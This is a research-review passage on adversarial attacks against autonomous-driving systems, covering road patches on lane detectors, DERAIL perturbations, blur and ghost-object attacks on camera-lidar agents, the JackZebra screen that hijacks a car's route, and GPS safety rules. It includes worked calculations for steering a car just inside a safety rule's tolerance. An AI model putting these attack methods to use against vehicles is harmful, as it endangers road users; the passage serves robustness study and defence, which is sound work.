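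Liang, Jiao and colleagues, in *WIP: End-to-End Analysis of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering Systems* (2021), traced in simulation how the road patch developed by Sato and colleagues affected this planner. As the car approached the patch, confidence in both lane lines dropped sharply, and the planner gave more weight to the suggested path. But the patch had also bent that path towards the opposite lane. The car moved more than a metre sideways and returned to its lane only after it had passed the patch.

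Suppose the patch shifts the detected lane centre by 0.2 metres and the suggested path by 1 metre. If the lane lines have a weight of 0.9, the planner's target is 0.28 metres off centre. If their weight falls to 0.2, the target is 0.84 metres off. The fallback came from the same network and image as the lane lines, but it would have helped if it had come from another sensor or a map.

It is debatable whether this counts against modular stacks. OpenPilot's planner combines elements of both designs, since the suggested path is closer to an end-to-end policy's output than to a lane line. In the comparison of lane detectors mentioned earlier, Sato and Chen ran a cleaner test that used only the lane lines. They connected four detectors to OpenPilot's steering control and made the car follow the middle of the detected lane. The table shows how often each attack pushed the car at least 0.735 metres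 in the intended direction within 2.5 seconds.

| Lane detector | White-box road patch | Black-box road patch | Line drawn on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 78% | 53% | 90% |
| SCNN | 78% | 43% | 58% |
| UltraFast | 75% | 50% | 83% |
| PolyLaneNet | 48% | 25% | 30% |

The steering control was the same in every case, so the choice of detector alone made a large difference. The planner and controller filtered out little of the error from the weaker detectors, even when the attack was a single drawn line. These setups were also unreliable without an attack, with the car straying at least as far from the human driver's path in 5% to 30% of drives.

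PolyLaneNet seems the most robust partly because the attack on it was weak. Drawn lines optimised against PolyLaneNet itself pushed the car out of position, in either direction, in 48% of drives. Lines optimised against LaneATT did so in 90% of drives when tested on PolyLaneNet, so the first attack evidently missed patterns that worked.

*Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, a University of Waterloo thesis, tests attacks on each stage of a CARLA agent separately. One network marks the lane, and a second calculates the steering angle from the lane mask and the camera image. Faint noise aimed at the steering network quickly made the car fail. Noise aimed at the lane network had to be much stronger to do comparable damage, and random noise of the same size had almost no effect on steering.

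This suggests that an interface such as a lane mask can block a lot of faint noise, at least when the attack targets the stage before it. But the steering network also receives the camera image, so an attacker who changes the image can bypass the mask. In that respect the steering network resembles a direct policy with an extra input, and it was the agent's weak point. Training it on attacked inputs made the car consistently safer. Testing a similar agent that steers from the mask alone would show how much of the weakness came from the raw image.

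### Planners that stop without being fooled

An attacker may not need to cause a perception error. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) looks for situations in which harmless objects make a planner stop the car or abandon a manoeuvre unnecessarily. This can happen even when the detector is correct. The fault is in the planner's caution, so better tracking or more sensors wouldn't remove it.

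The search tool, PlanFuzz, places physical objects around the car and checks whether the planner breaks a rule it should always follow, such as not stopping for an object well clear of the car's path. It also estimates how close each scene comes to triggering a fault and uses that estimate to choose which scenes to vary next. Wan and colleagues ran it on three planners from practical driving systems and found nine previously unknown faults, with no false positives. They also reproduced some of the resulting failures in simulation and with data recorded by real vehicles.

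Attacks of this kind mostly cause needless stops, so they count towards fragility only if the definition of harm includes such stops. They also weaken the argument that hand-written planning rules are safe because an attacker can't change them. An attacker with a copy of the rules can search for objects that trigger the wrong rule, without using a gradient. End-to-end policies have no such rules to search, but they may have learned similar habits from cautious human drivers. A tool that only moves objects and watches how the car responds could search for those habits too.

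## Whether learned redundancy, memory and replanning absorb perturbations

End-to-end policies lack the hand-written rules that let a tracker ignore brief errors, but they may learn to filter out errors in other ways. In the pedestrian scene, if an attack corrupts one camera image, a second camera or a lidar may still detect the pedestrian, and features carried forward from earlier frames may still represent her. If developers trained the network to detect road users and lanes as well as plan, its features may also be harder to disturb. And if the attack does change the planned path, the policy plans again from a new image a fraction of a second later.

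Each of these arguments relies on some kind of averaging. Suppose n sources estimate the pedestrian's distance, each with an independent random error of typical size σ. The mean of their estimates has a typical error of σ/√n, so four sources that are each wrong by about 2 metres give a mean that is wrong by about 1 metre. An attacker's errors don't cancel like this, because the attacker can push them all in the same direction. If the attacker controls k of the n sources and shifts each by e, the mean shifts by

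k × e / n

If a policy weights its four cameras equally, an attacker who controls one of them causes a quarter of the shift that controlling all four would cause. Memory doesn't reduce the shift if the attacker controls every frame in it. A trained network may also weight its sources unequally and rely most on the one under attack.

### One camera out of three

*Off the Rails* tests the value of extra cameras on DiffusionDrive and three versions of GTRS. All four planners use front-left, front and front-right cameras. In the main experiment, the attacker has the planner's weights but changes only the front image, by at most 8/255 per pixel.

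The scenes come from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. The planner outputs one path per scene, and a simulator moves the car along it for a few seconds while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The planner never receives an image from the car's new position, so the test isn't closed-loop, but it is more informative than planning error because it counts collisions. Each path gets a score from 0 to 1, and the score is 0 if the car is at fault in a collision or leaves the road.

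The researchers compared attacks with different goals. One pushes the network's image features as far as possible from their normal values, in any direction. Another increases the errors that training minimises. Their own attack, DERAIL, aims to produce unsafe paths, in which the car drives fast straight ahead, swings sideways or brakes abruptly.

| Planner | Score lost, feature attack | Score lost, training-error attack | Score lost, DERAIL | Collisions, no attack | Collisions, DERAIL |
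|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | −0.1% | 15.9% | 60.0% | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 20.4% | 46.0% | 80.1% | 11.3% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 23.1% | 45.0% | 72.9% | 9.5% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 19.1% | 16.8% | 39.8% | 7.9% | 25.8% |

The feature attack very slightly raised DiffusionDrive's score, so testing with that attack alone would have made the model look extremely robust. With the same pixel limit, DERAIL cut the score by 60% and raised the collision rate from 1% to 38%.

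The difference probably comes from how these planners choose a path. Each scores a list of candidate paths using the camera features and picks the one with the highest score. None of them applies a safety filter after that choice. Suppose the path that stops for a pedestrian scores 0.62 and the path that drives on scores 0.58. An attack that lowers both scores by 0.1 doesn't change the choice, but one that lowers the first by 0.03 and raises the second by 0.03 sends the car towards the pedestrian.

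The researchers also give a formula for the switch. Let m be the gap between the two scores, Δ the size of the change in the features, and L the most that a score can change per unit of Δ. Each score can move by at most L × Δ, so the attacker can close the gap only if

2 × L × Δ ≥ m

They present this condition as sufficient for a switch, but it is only necessary. A large change in the features may move both scores together, as in the example, and leave the same path ranked first. The formula can therefore show that a planner is safe from a small enough change, but the evidence that these planners are vulnerable comes from the experiments.

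The feature attack on DiffusionDrive may also have stalled. DERAIL starts from the unaltered image. If the feature attack did too, it had no useful gradient for its first step, because the altered and normal features were still identical. A random starting pattern avoids this problem. The researchers used one in another attack, which cut DiffusionDrive's score by 34%, but their description of the feature attack doesn't mention one. The feature attack affected the GTRS planners, so it can't have stalled completely there.

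DERAIL's figures are lower bounds, because a longer attack can cause more collisions. In a smaller test on GTRS-Aug, 20 gradient steps produced collisions in 51% of scenes, and 50 steps at the same pixel limit produced them in 61%. Quadrupling the pixel limit instead raised the rate only to 54%.

Another comparison, on a different set of drives, tests redundancy more directly. When the attacker altered only the left image, DiffusionDrive's collision rate rose from 0.9% to 41%, almost as high as the 44% for an attack on the front image. The two unaltered images, including the front one, hardly helped. Attacks on the side images affected GTRS-DP much less. Its collision rate rose from 15% to 19% when the attacker altered the right image, to 25% for the left and to 54% for the front.

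Three cameras facing different ways mainly give a planner wider coverage. The pedestrian 30 metres ahead would appear mostly in the front image, so the other two images couldn't correct an error there. These planners also join the three images into one panorama before the network processes them, so a change in one part can affect features elsewhere. Two cameras with the same view and separate networks would test redundancy better, especially if the planner could reject an image that was inconsistent with the other.

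### Cameras and a lidar

Lidar is more plausibly redundant, because it can detect the same pedestrian as a camera by different means. *AD²* runs closed-loop tests on TransFuser and InterFuser, two agents that combine camera images with lidar. Each drove a 1,130-metre route through dense traffic in CARLA. The researchers disturbed the camera images but not the lidar, satellite positioning or speedometer.

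They used no information from inside the agents and didn't aim for any particular mistake. The first attack blurs the images, imitating sound waves that shake a camera's stabiliser. The second adds faint "ghost objects" that lead object detectors to report things that aren't there, and the third adds coloured strips like those caused by electromagnetic interference. The simulation ran at 20 steps a second, and they applied each attack at every step, every fourth step or every eleventh (about twice a second). The table gives the driving scores for blur, for ghost objects with a limit of 8/255 and for the most severe strips. Without an attack, TransFuser scored 100 and InterFuser 74.2.

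| Agent | Attack | Every step | Every 4th step | Every 11th step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | Blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| TransFuser | Ghost objects | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 |
| TransFuser | Coloured strips | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 |
| InterFuser | Blur | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| InterFuser | Ghost objects | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| InterFuser | Coloured strips | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100 |

Under continuous blur, TransFuser collided 11 times, ran three red lights and got stuck after 65% of the route. Lidar can detect most things a car might hit, though not the color of a traffic light, so its data probably contained the information needed to avoid many of those collisions, but the network didn't use it well enough. TransFuser mixes camera and lidar features at several points in the network. If its training data contained only images and scans that agreed, training did little to prepare it for cases where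 they conflict.

A modular stack with a separate lidar detector has an advantage because blurring the camera image can't change that detector's output. The stack still receives the lidar bounding box, and its fusion rules determine whether it's used. The advantage disappears if the rules require a detection from both sensors, or if an attacker fools both, as Cao and colleagues did with their traffic cone.

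InterFuser generally lost less performance under attack than TransFuser, but the researchers credit its hand-written safety controller, so the result isn't clear evidence that learned fusion absorbs perturbations. The controller also made InterFuser drive so cautiously that it ran out of time on the route when there was no attack.

The smaller differences in the table probably mean little, because the researchers used a single route and don't report repeated runs. Three of the attacked InterFuser runs scored 100, higher than the run without an attack. Coloured strips didn't harm TransFuser when they appeared at every fourth step, but harmed it a lot when they appeared at every eleventh. The collapse under continuous blur is harder to attribute to chance, since both agents lost at least 98% of their score.

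### More training tasks

*Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) makes the most direct case for training a network on several tasks. On two datasets, attacks became harder as they targeted more tasks. Networks trained on several tasks at once also seemed more robust when an attacker targeted only one.

Gradient averaging explains the first finding. Suppose an attacker wants to increase the average error over M tasks, and the gradient for each task has length g. If the gradients point in unrelated directions, their average has length g/√M. With four tasks, each small step by the attacker does half as much damage to the average as it would to a single task. The effect is weaker if the tasks depend on the same features. For example, detection and planning both need the pedestrian's position, so their gradients may point in similar directions.

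However, an attacker who wants the car to hit a pedestrian doesn't need to corrupt the lane map too. The results for DiffusionDrive fit this. Its training error combines mistakes in the planned path, in a map-like view of the scene and in the detection of other road users. Attacking all three together cut its score by 16%, while attacking the path alone cut it by 60%.

Mao and colleagues' second finding is the more relevant one for protecting a car, because it concerns attacks on a single task. To test it on a planner, researchers would need to train two copies of the same network, one only to plan and the other on detection and mapping too, and then attack the planned path of each in the same way. The comparisons available for driving planners are much less controlled. UniAD has an occupancy task that VAD lacks, yet the attacks on recorded data moved UniAD's path further. The two planners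 differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence against a general rule that training on more tasks makes a planner more robust.

GTRS offers a slightly closer comparison. GTRS-DP judges each candidate path by how well it imitates a human driver. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense also predict whether the path would cause a collision, leave the road or come too close to another vehicle, among other things. Under DERAIL, GTRS-Dense lost 40% of its score, half as much as GTRS-DP, while GTRS-Aug lost 73%. The researchers suggest that combining several safety predictions helped GTRS-Dense, but those predictions alone can't explain its smaller loss, because GTRS-Aug makes them too. The two models also differ in their training and in how many candidate paths they choose from (16,384 for GTRS-Dense and 8,192 for GTRS-Aug).

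These predictions all use the same camera features, so an attack that corrupts the features can mislead several of them at once. The attack also increased the share of GTRS-Dense's paths with uncomfortable braking or turning from under 1% to 43%. Whether this counts as harm depends on the definition, but hard braking can cause a crash in close traffic.

### Memory of earlier frames

A policy with memory can go on representing the pedestrian when one image is bad. The simplest kind of memory is a running average. Suppose the policy updates its estimate h from each new reading x by

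hₜ = 0.9 × hₜ₋₁ + 0.1 × xₜ

If the attacker adds an error of 1 to a single reading, the estimate is wrong by only 0.1, which is the dilution that supporters of end-to-end driving have in mind. But the error then fades by only 10% a frame. If the attacker corrupts ten frames in a row, the estimate is wrong by 0.65, and it takes another 18 clean frames for the error to fall below 0.1. At 20 frames a second, that is almost a second of driving, whereas a policy without memory would have recovered at the first clean frame.

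Learned memory is more complicated than a running average, and an attacker can exploit that. In *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked five trackers that, much like UniAD's tracking stage, carry a query feature for each object from frame to frame. They agree that memory weakens an error confined to one frame, but argue that it also lets a corrupted feature damage later ones, since each feature is computed from the one before.

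Their first attack exploits the limited number of objects that these trackers can follow at once. It makes the tracker follow persistent invented objects until they displace real ones. If a planner used such a tracker, the pedestrian stepping out from behind the van might never be tracked. The second attack makes each object's feature differ from its earlier value and shrinks it towards zero, so the tracker no longer recognises the object. Both attacks change only the images, but the attacker needs the tracker's weights.

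On two collections of pedestrian videos, the attacks cut a combined measure of tracking accuracy by up to about 30 points out of 100. In the worst cases, the trackers also confused one person with another more than ten times as often. These figures don't separate damage during the attack from damage that persisted afterwards. A more direct test of memory would corrupt a few frames, stop, and count how many clean frames the tracker needs to recover. The experiments also had no planner or vehicle, so it is unclear how much the attacks would affect driving. A tracker that gives a pedestrian a new identity can still locate her, which may be enough for the car to stop.

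Conventional trackers also have a memory that attackers can exploit, and the tracker hijacking by Jia and colleagues did so in much the same way. Bouzidi and colleagues argue that conventional trackers, unlike these, keep an error from spreading because they match objects separately in each frame. The hijacking shows that an error can still persist through a conventional tracker's memory. The conventional tracker's advantage is that engineers can check its velocity estimate more easily than a query feature.

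Earlier frames can also help a system notice an attack. The detector proposed in *AD²* compares images from three cameras with overlapping views, at the current step and the one before. On a route it hadn't trained on, it classified all 4,450 examples correctly, including 1,780 normal ones. The actual false-alarm rate could still be about 0.17% given that number of normal examples, which would mean a false alarm about every 30 seconds at 20 frames a second.

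The researchers also trained the detector on the same three attacks they tested it on. They didn't test it against an attacker who knew about it, arguing that such an attacker would need extremely precise sound waves or electromagnetic signals. That may be true of blur and coloured strips, but not of ghost objects, which the attacker adds to the digital image. A poster on a van poses a different problem because it is physically part of the scene, so it looks consistent across cameras and frames.

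### Replanning many times a second

Replanning limits how far one bad plan can take the car. A car travelling at 10 metres a second with its heading wrong by 5 degrees moves about 4 centimetres sideways in a twentieth of a second, which nobody will notice if the next plan corrects the heading. If the attack keeps the heading wrong for a whole second, the car moves 87 centimetres sideways, about half its own width.

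The intermittent attacks in *AD²* support this for steering. When the researchers blurred every eleventh image, TransFuser was on average 22 centimetres from the centre of its lane, compared with 23 centimetres without an attack. When they blurred every image, the average rose to 1.47 metres.

The attacks put more than lane position at risk, however. The researchers made 12 runs with an attack at every eleventh step, and in 11 of them the agent hit something or ran a red light. Neither agent did so in its one run without an attack. If a policy misses the right moment to brake, a better plan half a second later can't always make up for it. But both agents may also be prone to such mistakes in heavy traffic and may have been lucky in the runs without an attack.

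An attacker who watches the victim's car can respond to each new plan. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Crash* with JackZebra, an attack that aims to take the victim to a different destination without a crash. The attacker's car drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim and has a screen on its back. A rear-facing camera tracks the victim's movement, and the attacker's software chooses which of five patterns to display, each designed to make the victim steer in a particular direction. If the victim starts to turn back towards its own route, the screen switches to a pattern that pushes it the other way.

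They tested two driving agents in CARLA: SimLingo, a vision-language model adapted for driving, and TCP, the smaller network that Wong and colleagues also attacked. The attacker had the agent's weights while preparing the patterns but couldn't observe its outputs or planned route during the drive. A hijack counted as successful if the agent came within a few metres of the attacker's chosen destination.

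| Intersections on the route | SimLingo | TCP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| All routes | 34 of 39 | 34 of 39 |

Both agents replanned throughout these drives and received navigation data for their own routes, yet the attacker diverted each on 87% of the routes. The attacker's success rate across both agents fell from 96% on routes with one intersection to 77% on routes with three. If the victim had an independent 8% chance of escaping at each intersection, the attacker would succeed on 78% of routes with three intersections but only 43% with ten. However, Sun and colleagues attribute most of the attacker's failures to simulator crashes, traffic lights that separated the cars and roads too narrow for both vehicles. The decline may therefore have little to do with the agents' ability to recover.

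The main results don't include a control in which the same lead car shows a blank screen. Policies trained on human driving may tend to follow the car in front anyway, so it is unclear how many of the 34 diversions the patterns caused. The patterns also seem to have given only loose control over steering. After the screen changed, the victim's steering moved in the intended direction 73% of the time for SimLingo and about 78% for TCP, while chance alone might give about 50%.

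A small test on an indoor track provides better evidence that the patterns matter. A model car that used TCP steered almost straight without a pattern. When a phone screen on the car ahead showed the "left" pattern, the model car steered 20 degrees left on average, and with the "right" pattern it steered 13 degrees right. Although the test was at toy scale, the change of direction is hard to explain by a tendency to follow the car ahead.

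On one route, Sun and colleagues tried the attack in 14 combinations of weather and light. It failed in three, two of them with heavy rain. A filter that smooths suspicious parts of the image cut successful diversions of TCP from 13 of 14 routes to 9. But in four of the five attacks that failed with the filter, TCP still followed at least 98% of the attacker's route, so the filter did little to protect it in those cases. Patterns made for one version of TCP mostly worked on two other versions, which suggests that an attacker might not need the exact weights.

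These results seem to conflict with those of Wong and colleagues, whose patch couldn't push TCP out of its lane while the agent's GPS-based rules were on. JackZebra's screen stays in front of the victim and changes as the victim moves, which may be enough to explain the difference. The two groups may also have used different versions of TCP with different rules.

A car hijacked by JackZebra may obey almost every traffic law and never hit anything, so a test that counts only collisions would not detect the attack. The car's planned path may also look reasonable in every frame. Researchers would also have to count arrival at the wrong place as harm. Modular stacks usually take their route from a map, which a pattern on another car seems unlikely to change. But nobody seems to have tested JackZebra on a modular stack, and an attacker could still try to shift the detected lane lines or the car's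 estimated position.

### Random patterns and optimised ones

*Off the Rails* also compares random and optimised patterns in the same scenes. The researchers digitally placed a patch on the back of a vehicle 5 to 10 metres ahead. The patch covered half the vehicle's height and half its width in the image. The table gives the share of planned paths that ended in a collision.

| Planner | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
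|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The random patches had almost no effect on any of the four planners. The collision rates are a much better guide to this than the paper's "attack success rate", which counts any fall in the score, however small. By that measure, random patches succeeded in 42% to 55% of cases and optimised ones in 51% to 69%.

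The researchers optimised a separate patch for each recorded drive and tested it on that same drive. A real poster printed before the attacker knew the scene would probably cause fewer collisions.

The ranking of the planners depends heavily on the attack. Under DERAIL's pixel changes, collisions rose by 39 percentage points for GTRS-DP and 37 for DiffusionDrive, so the two look about equally fragile. Under the patch, they rose by 1 point for GTRS-DP and 12 for DiffusionDrive. The GTRS-DP patch might have been badly optimised, since a fixed noise pattern covering the whole front image raised the same planner's collision rate from 15% to 45%.

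The direction of a perturbation explains much of the gap between random and optimised attacks. The researchers calculated a gradient that pointed towards a collision and measured how well each attack's gradient agreed with it, on a scale from −1 to 1. DERAIL averaged 0.35 on one drive and 0.50 on another. An attack that only increased the training error averaged about zero on both, so nearly all of its perturbation did nothing to bring the car closer to a crash. Random noise is also mostly wasted, because an image can change in millions of directions and few of them lead to a collision.

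Simple image filters didn't reliably remove DERAIL's perturbations. Smoothing reduced DiffusionDrive's collision rate under attack from 44% to 27%, but did almost nothing for the GTRS planners. These tests favoured the defence, because the attacker hadn't adapted to any of the filters. Changing the model gave more protection than filtering. Noise made for DiffusionDrive hardly affected GTRS, and vice versa, although the paper gives no figures for this.

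The case for end-to-end robustness is therefore strongest for weak or brief untargeted disturbances. Random patches mostly have little effect on planners, and replanning keeps a car in its lane when only an occasional image is bad. Persistent blur, however, makes the fusion agents fail even though it is untargeted. Against adaptive attackers, extra cameras and replanning gave little protection in these experiments, and memory gave the attacker something else to corrupt. Training on more tasks might still help, but no experiment here isolates its effect on a planner. The experiments undermine the claim that end-to-end policies absorb attacks, but they don't show that these policies are more fragile than modular stacks, because none of them tested a modular stack with the same sensors against the same attacks.

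## Rules and safety layers placed after the network

A car doesn't have to follow every path its network plans. InterFuser generally kept more of its driving score under attack than TransFuser did, which the researchers attributed to a hand-written controller placed after its network. Developers can add a controller or rules after any network, so a car's robustness may depend more on these checks than on its architecture.

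A safety layer compares the plan with other evidence, such as the car's GPS position or a list of nearby obstacles. If the two agree, the car follows the plan. Otherwise the layer substitutes a fallback, such as steering back to the route or braking. An attacker can look for a harmful plan that the layer accepts, or corrupt the evidence it relies on. If the fallback can cause harm, as hard braking can on a motorway, the attacker can also try to trigger it.

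The planners in *Off the Rails* have no such layer, so the collisions in that study reflect the networks alone.

### Patches that stop the car

Wong and colleagues attacked three complete driving agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, without changing their code, weights or settings. All three come from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public driving competition, and use cameras without lidar. NEAT plans waypoints, Rails outputs steering and braking commands directly, and TCP does both.

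TCP and NEAT also have a GPS rule. The competition gives them a list of target points along the route. If the planned waypoints point too far away from the next target, the agent ignores them and steers towards the target.

The researchers chose a straight road and a right turn in Town 2, one of CARLA's maps, where all three agents drove without errors. They recorded each agent's camera images there, pasted a patch into the images at the right size and angle, and optimised the patch using the network's weights. For the waypoint planners, a stopping patch pulled all the waypoints towards the car, which a controller converts into a very low speed. For Rails, it increased the braking command.

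The stopping patches worked on all three agents, and none of the cars finished its route. In control tests on TCP, the car drove past a patch of random noise and past a patch optimised without corrections for the simulator's lighting, so it wasn't just reacting to a strange object. Three repeats gave the same result. However, the researchers had switched off CARLA's lighting effects on the patch, which made it look more like a screen than a printed poster. A poster in shade or low sun might work less well.

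The GPS rule couldn't have prevented these stops because it checks only the plan's direction, and a stationary car can still point the right way. More generally, a safety layer has to accept most plans to stop, since the car will sometimes need to. To reject a needless stop, the layer would need its own evidence that the road is clear, and it would cause a crash if that evidence were wrong.

### Patches that steer it

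The researchers designed the steering patches to send the car left into the opposing lane on the straight road, and to make it carry straight on at the turn. They used two patches of 6 square metres each, compared with one of 4 square metres for the stopping attack.

At first, every steering attack failed. The patches changed the direction the networks planned, but the commands sent to the wheels stayed close to normal. To find out why, Wong and colleagues switched off the GPS rules. They also replaced the network's planned direction with a constant false one, as if an attacker had complete control of the network's steering output.

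| Test | GPS rule | TCP | NEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | On | Stays in lane | Stays in lane |
| Patch | Off | Leaves lane | Stays in lane |
| Constant false direction | On | Stays in lane | Stays in lane |
| Constant false direction | Off | Leaves lane | Leaves lane |

The third row is the best evidence for the rule. The cars stayed in their lanes even though the researchers set the network's output directly, whereas a patch can only influence it.

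The researchers suggest that NEAT's PID controller blocked the patch when the rule was off. This explanation is incomplete, because the last row shows that the same controller let a constant false direction through. The patch probably changed NEAT's plan too little or too briefly to get past the controller. At the turn, it only weakened the planned right turn, and a controller that responds partly to past errors can smooth out a short change. A stronger or longer-lasting patch might succeed.

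Wong and colleagues also examined the routes used in the competition and found that TCP's GPS rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in Town 2. Attacks might also fail in the remaining locations, because the network or the controller might resist them.

The experiment covers only two places on one map, and the paper reports repeated trials only for the stopping attack on TCP. It also gives no steering results for Rails, which would have been a useful comparison because it doesn't use GPS targets. Most importantly, the attackers optimised their patches against the network without accounting for the rule.

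### Steering within the rule's tolerance

An attacker who knew the rule could try to bend the path by slightly less than the amount that triggers it. Suppose, as a simplification, that the rule acts only when the planned direction differs from the direction of the next target by more than τ radians. If the attacker keeps the difference just below τ, the car starts to drift out of its lane at an angle of about τ.

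As the car drifts, the direct line to the target begins to point back towards the lane, so the rule allows less and less further drift. If the car has moved y metres sideways and the target is r metres ahead, the line points back by about y/r radians. The car therefore drifts outwards at an angle of τ − y/r, and stops moving outwards when y/r equals τ. For a target that starts D metres ahead on a straight road, the largest sideways movement is about

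D × τ / e

where e is approximately 2.718. With a target 30 metres ahead and a tolerance of 10 degrees (0.175 radians), the car can move 1.9 metres. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane crosses the line after 0.85 metres. To prevent this, the tolerance would have to be below about 4.4 degrees.

Such a strict rule would fail on bends. On a curve with a radius of 100 metres, the correct path starts out 8.6 degrees away from the direction of a target 30 metres along the road. A rule with a 4.4-degree tolerance would reject that path and send the car straight at the target. The car would then pass 1.1 metres inside the centre of its lane and cross the lane line.

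The deviation and distance limits in the actual rules differ between agents, so these figures don't predict how far TCP or NEAT would move. They show why engineers can't block every attack just by tightening a GPS rule. A map with the full shape of the lane would allow a tighter check than a few target points, provided the car knows its position accurately.

### When GPS targets mislead the car

Driving towards GPS targets also causes mistakes even when there is no attacker. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger studied this in CARLA, where the targets lie in the centre of the lane and are about 30 metres apart on average. They trained one version of TransFuser with these targets and another with simple instructions such as "turn right at the next intersection".

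The version with targets completed 84% of its routes on average and never took a wrong turn or strayed more than 30 metres from its lane. The version with instructions completed 56% and went off its route 0.86 times per kilometre. When the researchers forced a car out of its lane, networks with GPS targets planned a path towards the nearest target, which brought the car back.

The same habit fails when the next target is far away around a bend. In two examples at night, TCP and TransFuser headed straight for the target and drove into the opposing lane. TransFuser's map of the road was quite accurate, but its planned path didn't follow it. Replacing the part of the network that averaged away spatial detail raised route completion from 84% to 93% and roughly halved collisions with fixed objects such as poles.

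Wong and colleagues cite this work as evidence that GPS rules cause errors in normal driving. The evidence is indirect, because Jaeger and colleagues studied a shortcut that the networks had learned, not a hand-written rule. But a rule that steers towards the same points would cut the same corners. On a bend with a radius of 30 metres, the straight line to a target 30 metres along the road passes up to 3.7 metres inside the lane's centre, slightly more than the width of a lane.

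The learned habit could also make a network harder to attack through its cameras, because the GPS target gives it another cue. However, the habit didn't protect TCP from the steering patch once the rule was off.

A GPS rule also gives an attacker a reason to falsify the car's position. If the falsified position is three metres to the right of the true one, the next target appears three metres too far to the left. The rule could then reject a correct plan and steer the car out of its lane. The attacker in the CARLA experiment couldn't alter GPS data. Jaeger and colleagues warn that accurate positions and maps, which CARLA provides, may not be available on real roads.

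### The disagreement over TCP

The GPS rule kept TCP in its lane in one study, but in another the JackZebra screen diverted TCP to the wrong destination on 34 of 39 routes. It is unclear whether the rule was active in the second study. Sun and colleagues say that they used TCP's default settings and that PID controllers turned its waypoints into steering and throttle, but they don't mention the rule.

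JackZebra's success would be surprising if the rule had been active at all times. After a wrong turn, the next target on the original route would usually lie well to one side of the car or behind it. The rule should have steered the car back, yet Sun and colleagues diverted TCP even on most of the routes with three intersections.

One possible explanation is that their version of TCP had no such rule. Wong and colleagues used the competition agent in CARLA 0.9.10. Sun and colleagues ran CARLA 0.9.15 with routes from Bench2Drive, a newer benchmark, and apparently used a version of TCP adapted for it. The two versions could have different software around almost the same network.

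The rule might also have been active but ineffective. It depends on distance as well as direction, so it may not apply when the next target is too far away, and JackZebra could exploit that gap. The attack might also work through TCP's direct steering commands. According to Jaeger and colleagues, TCP mixes these commands with the steering from its waypoints, in proportions that depend on whether the car is turning. If the rule corrects only the waypoint direction, some of the attacker's influence could remain in the direct commands.

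Sun and colleagues also varied the navigation signals, within a limit, to make the attack as hard as possible while they optimised JackZebra's patterns, which was not done for the road patches. This could help a pattern work even when the network's GPS target points the other way. But it prepares the pattern only for changes in the network's inputs, so a rule that replaces the network's output would still block it.

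The toy-car test can't show whether GPS rules stop these attacks, because the victim's only instruction was to go straight. The two simulation results don't strictly contradict each other, since the GPS rule makes steering attacks impossible in only some locations, but the published descriptions don't give enough detail to reconcile them. JackZebra's success is therefore weak evidence that GPS rules fail, and the earlier simulation result doesn't show that they would stop a screen that responds to the victim's movements.

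A safety layer that checked only for dangerous driving would probably miss JackZebra, as would a test that counts only collisions. SimLingo braked hard an average of 44 times while following the attacker, compared with 97 times in ordinary driving on the same routes. It ran no red lights in either case, but it failed to stop properly at two of five stop signs under attack, compared with none in ordinary driving. A layer that checked the car's route would be much more likely to catch the attack.

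### UniAD's collision correction

After UniAD plans a path, a safety layer adjusts it to avoid collisions. An optimisation program moves the waypoints away from areas that UniAD predicts will be occupied, and balances this against keeping them close to the original path. The adjustment isn't learned, but it depends on UniAD's learned occupancy prediction.

Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, tested this correction in closed-loop simulation with a neural renderer, which learns a scene from recorded images and can show it from new positions. They used 14 nuScenes drives to create scenes in which the car would hit another vehicle in about four seconds if it kept its speed and steering. The other vehicle was stationary in the car's lane, coming towards it or crossing its path. The researchers ran each scene 100 times with small changes.

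VAD doesn't normally have this correction, so they added one that uses VAD's predictions of how other vehicles will move. For comparison, they also tested a simple rule that used UniAD's detections and braked when an object was within two metres to either side of the car's centre line and less than two seconds ahead.

| System | Stationary car | Oncoming car | Crossing car | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
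| UniAD, no correction | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 88.6% |
| UniAD, with correction | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 68.7% |
| VAD, no correction | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% | 92.5% |
| VAD, with correction | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Simple braking rule | 9.6% | 100% | 100% | 69.9% |

The table gives collision rates. The uncorrected planners usually hit a stationary car even though they had detected it. At distances of 5 to 25 metres, UniAD detected the car 97% to 98% of the time. The simple rule used the same detections and avoided the car in about nine out of ten runs. This is strong evidence that a layer after the network can prevent planner failures, at least when perception works.

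Braking alone can't prevent a collision with an oncoming car, but it can reduce the impact speed. The researchers score each collision as 4 × (1 − v/v₀), where v is the relative speed at impact and v₀ is what that speed would be if the car did nothing. The simple rule scored 1.80 against oncoming cars, so it reduced the impact speed by about 45% on average. Uncorrected UniAD scored 0.10, and most of that came from the few runs without a collision, which earned five points each. It therefore barely slowed down in the rest.

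The correction sometimes made matters worse. It moved each waypoint separately and didn't allow enough for the car's size, so the car could clip an obstacle it was trying to avoid. In the worst cases, it pushed waypoints in opposite directions, and the car steered into the other vehicle and accelerated just before impact.

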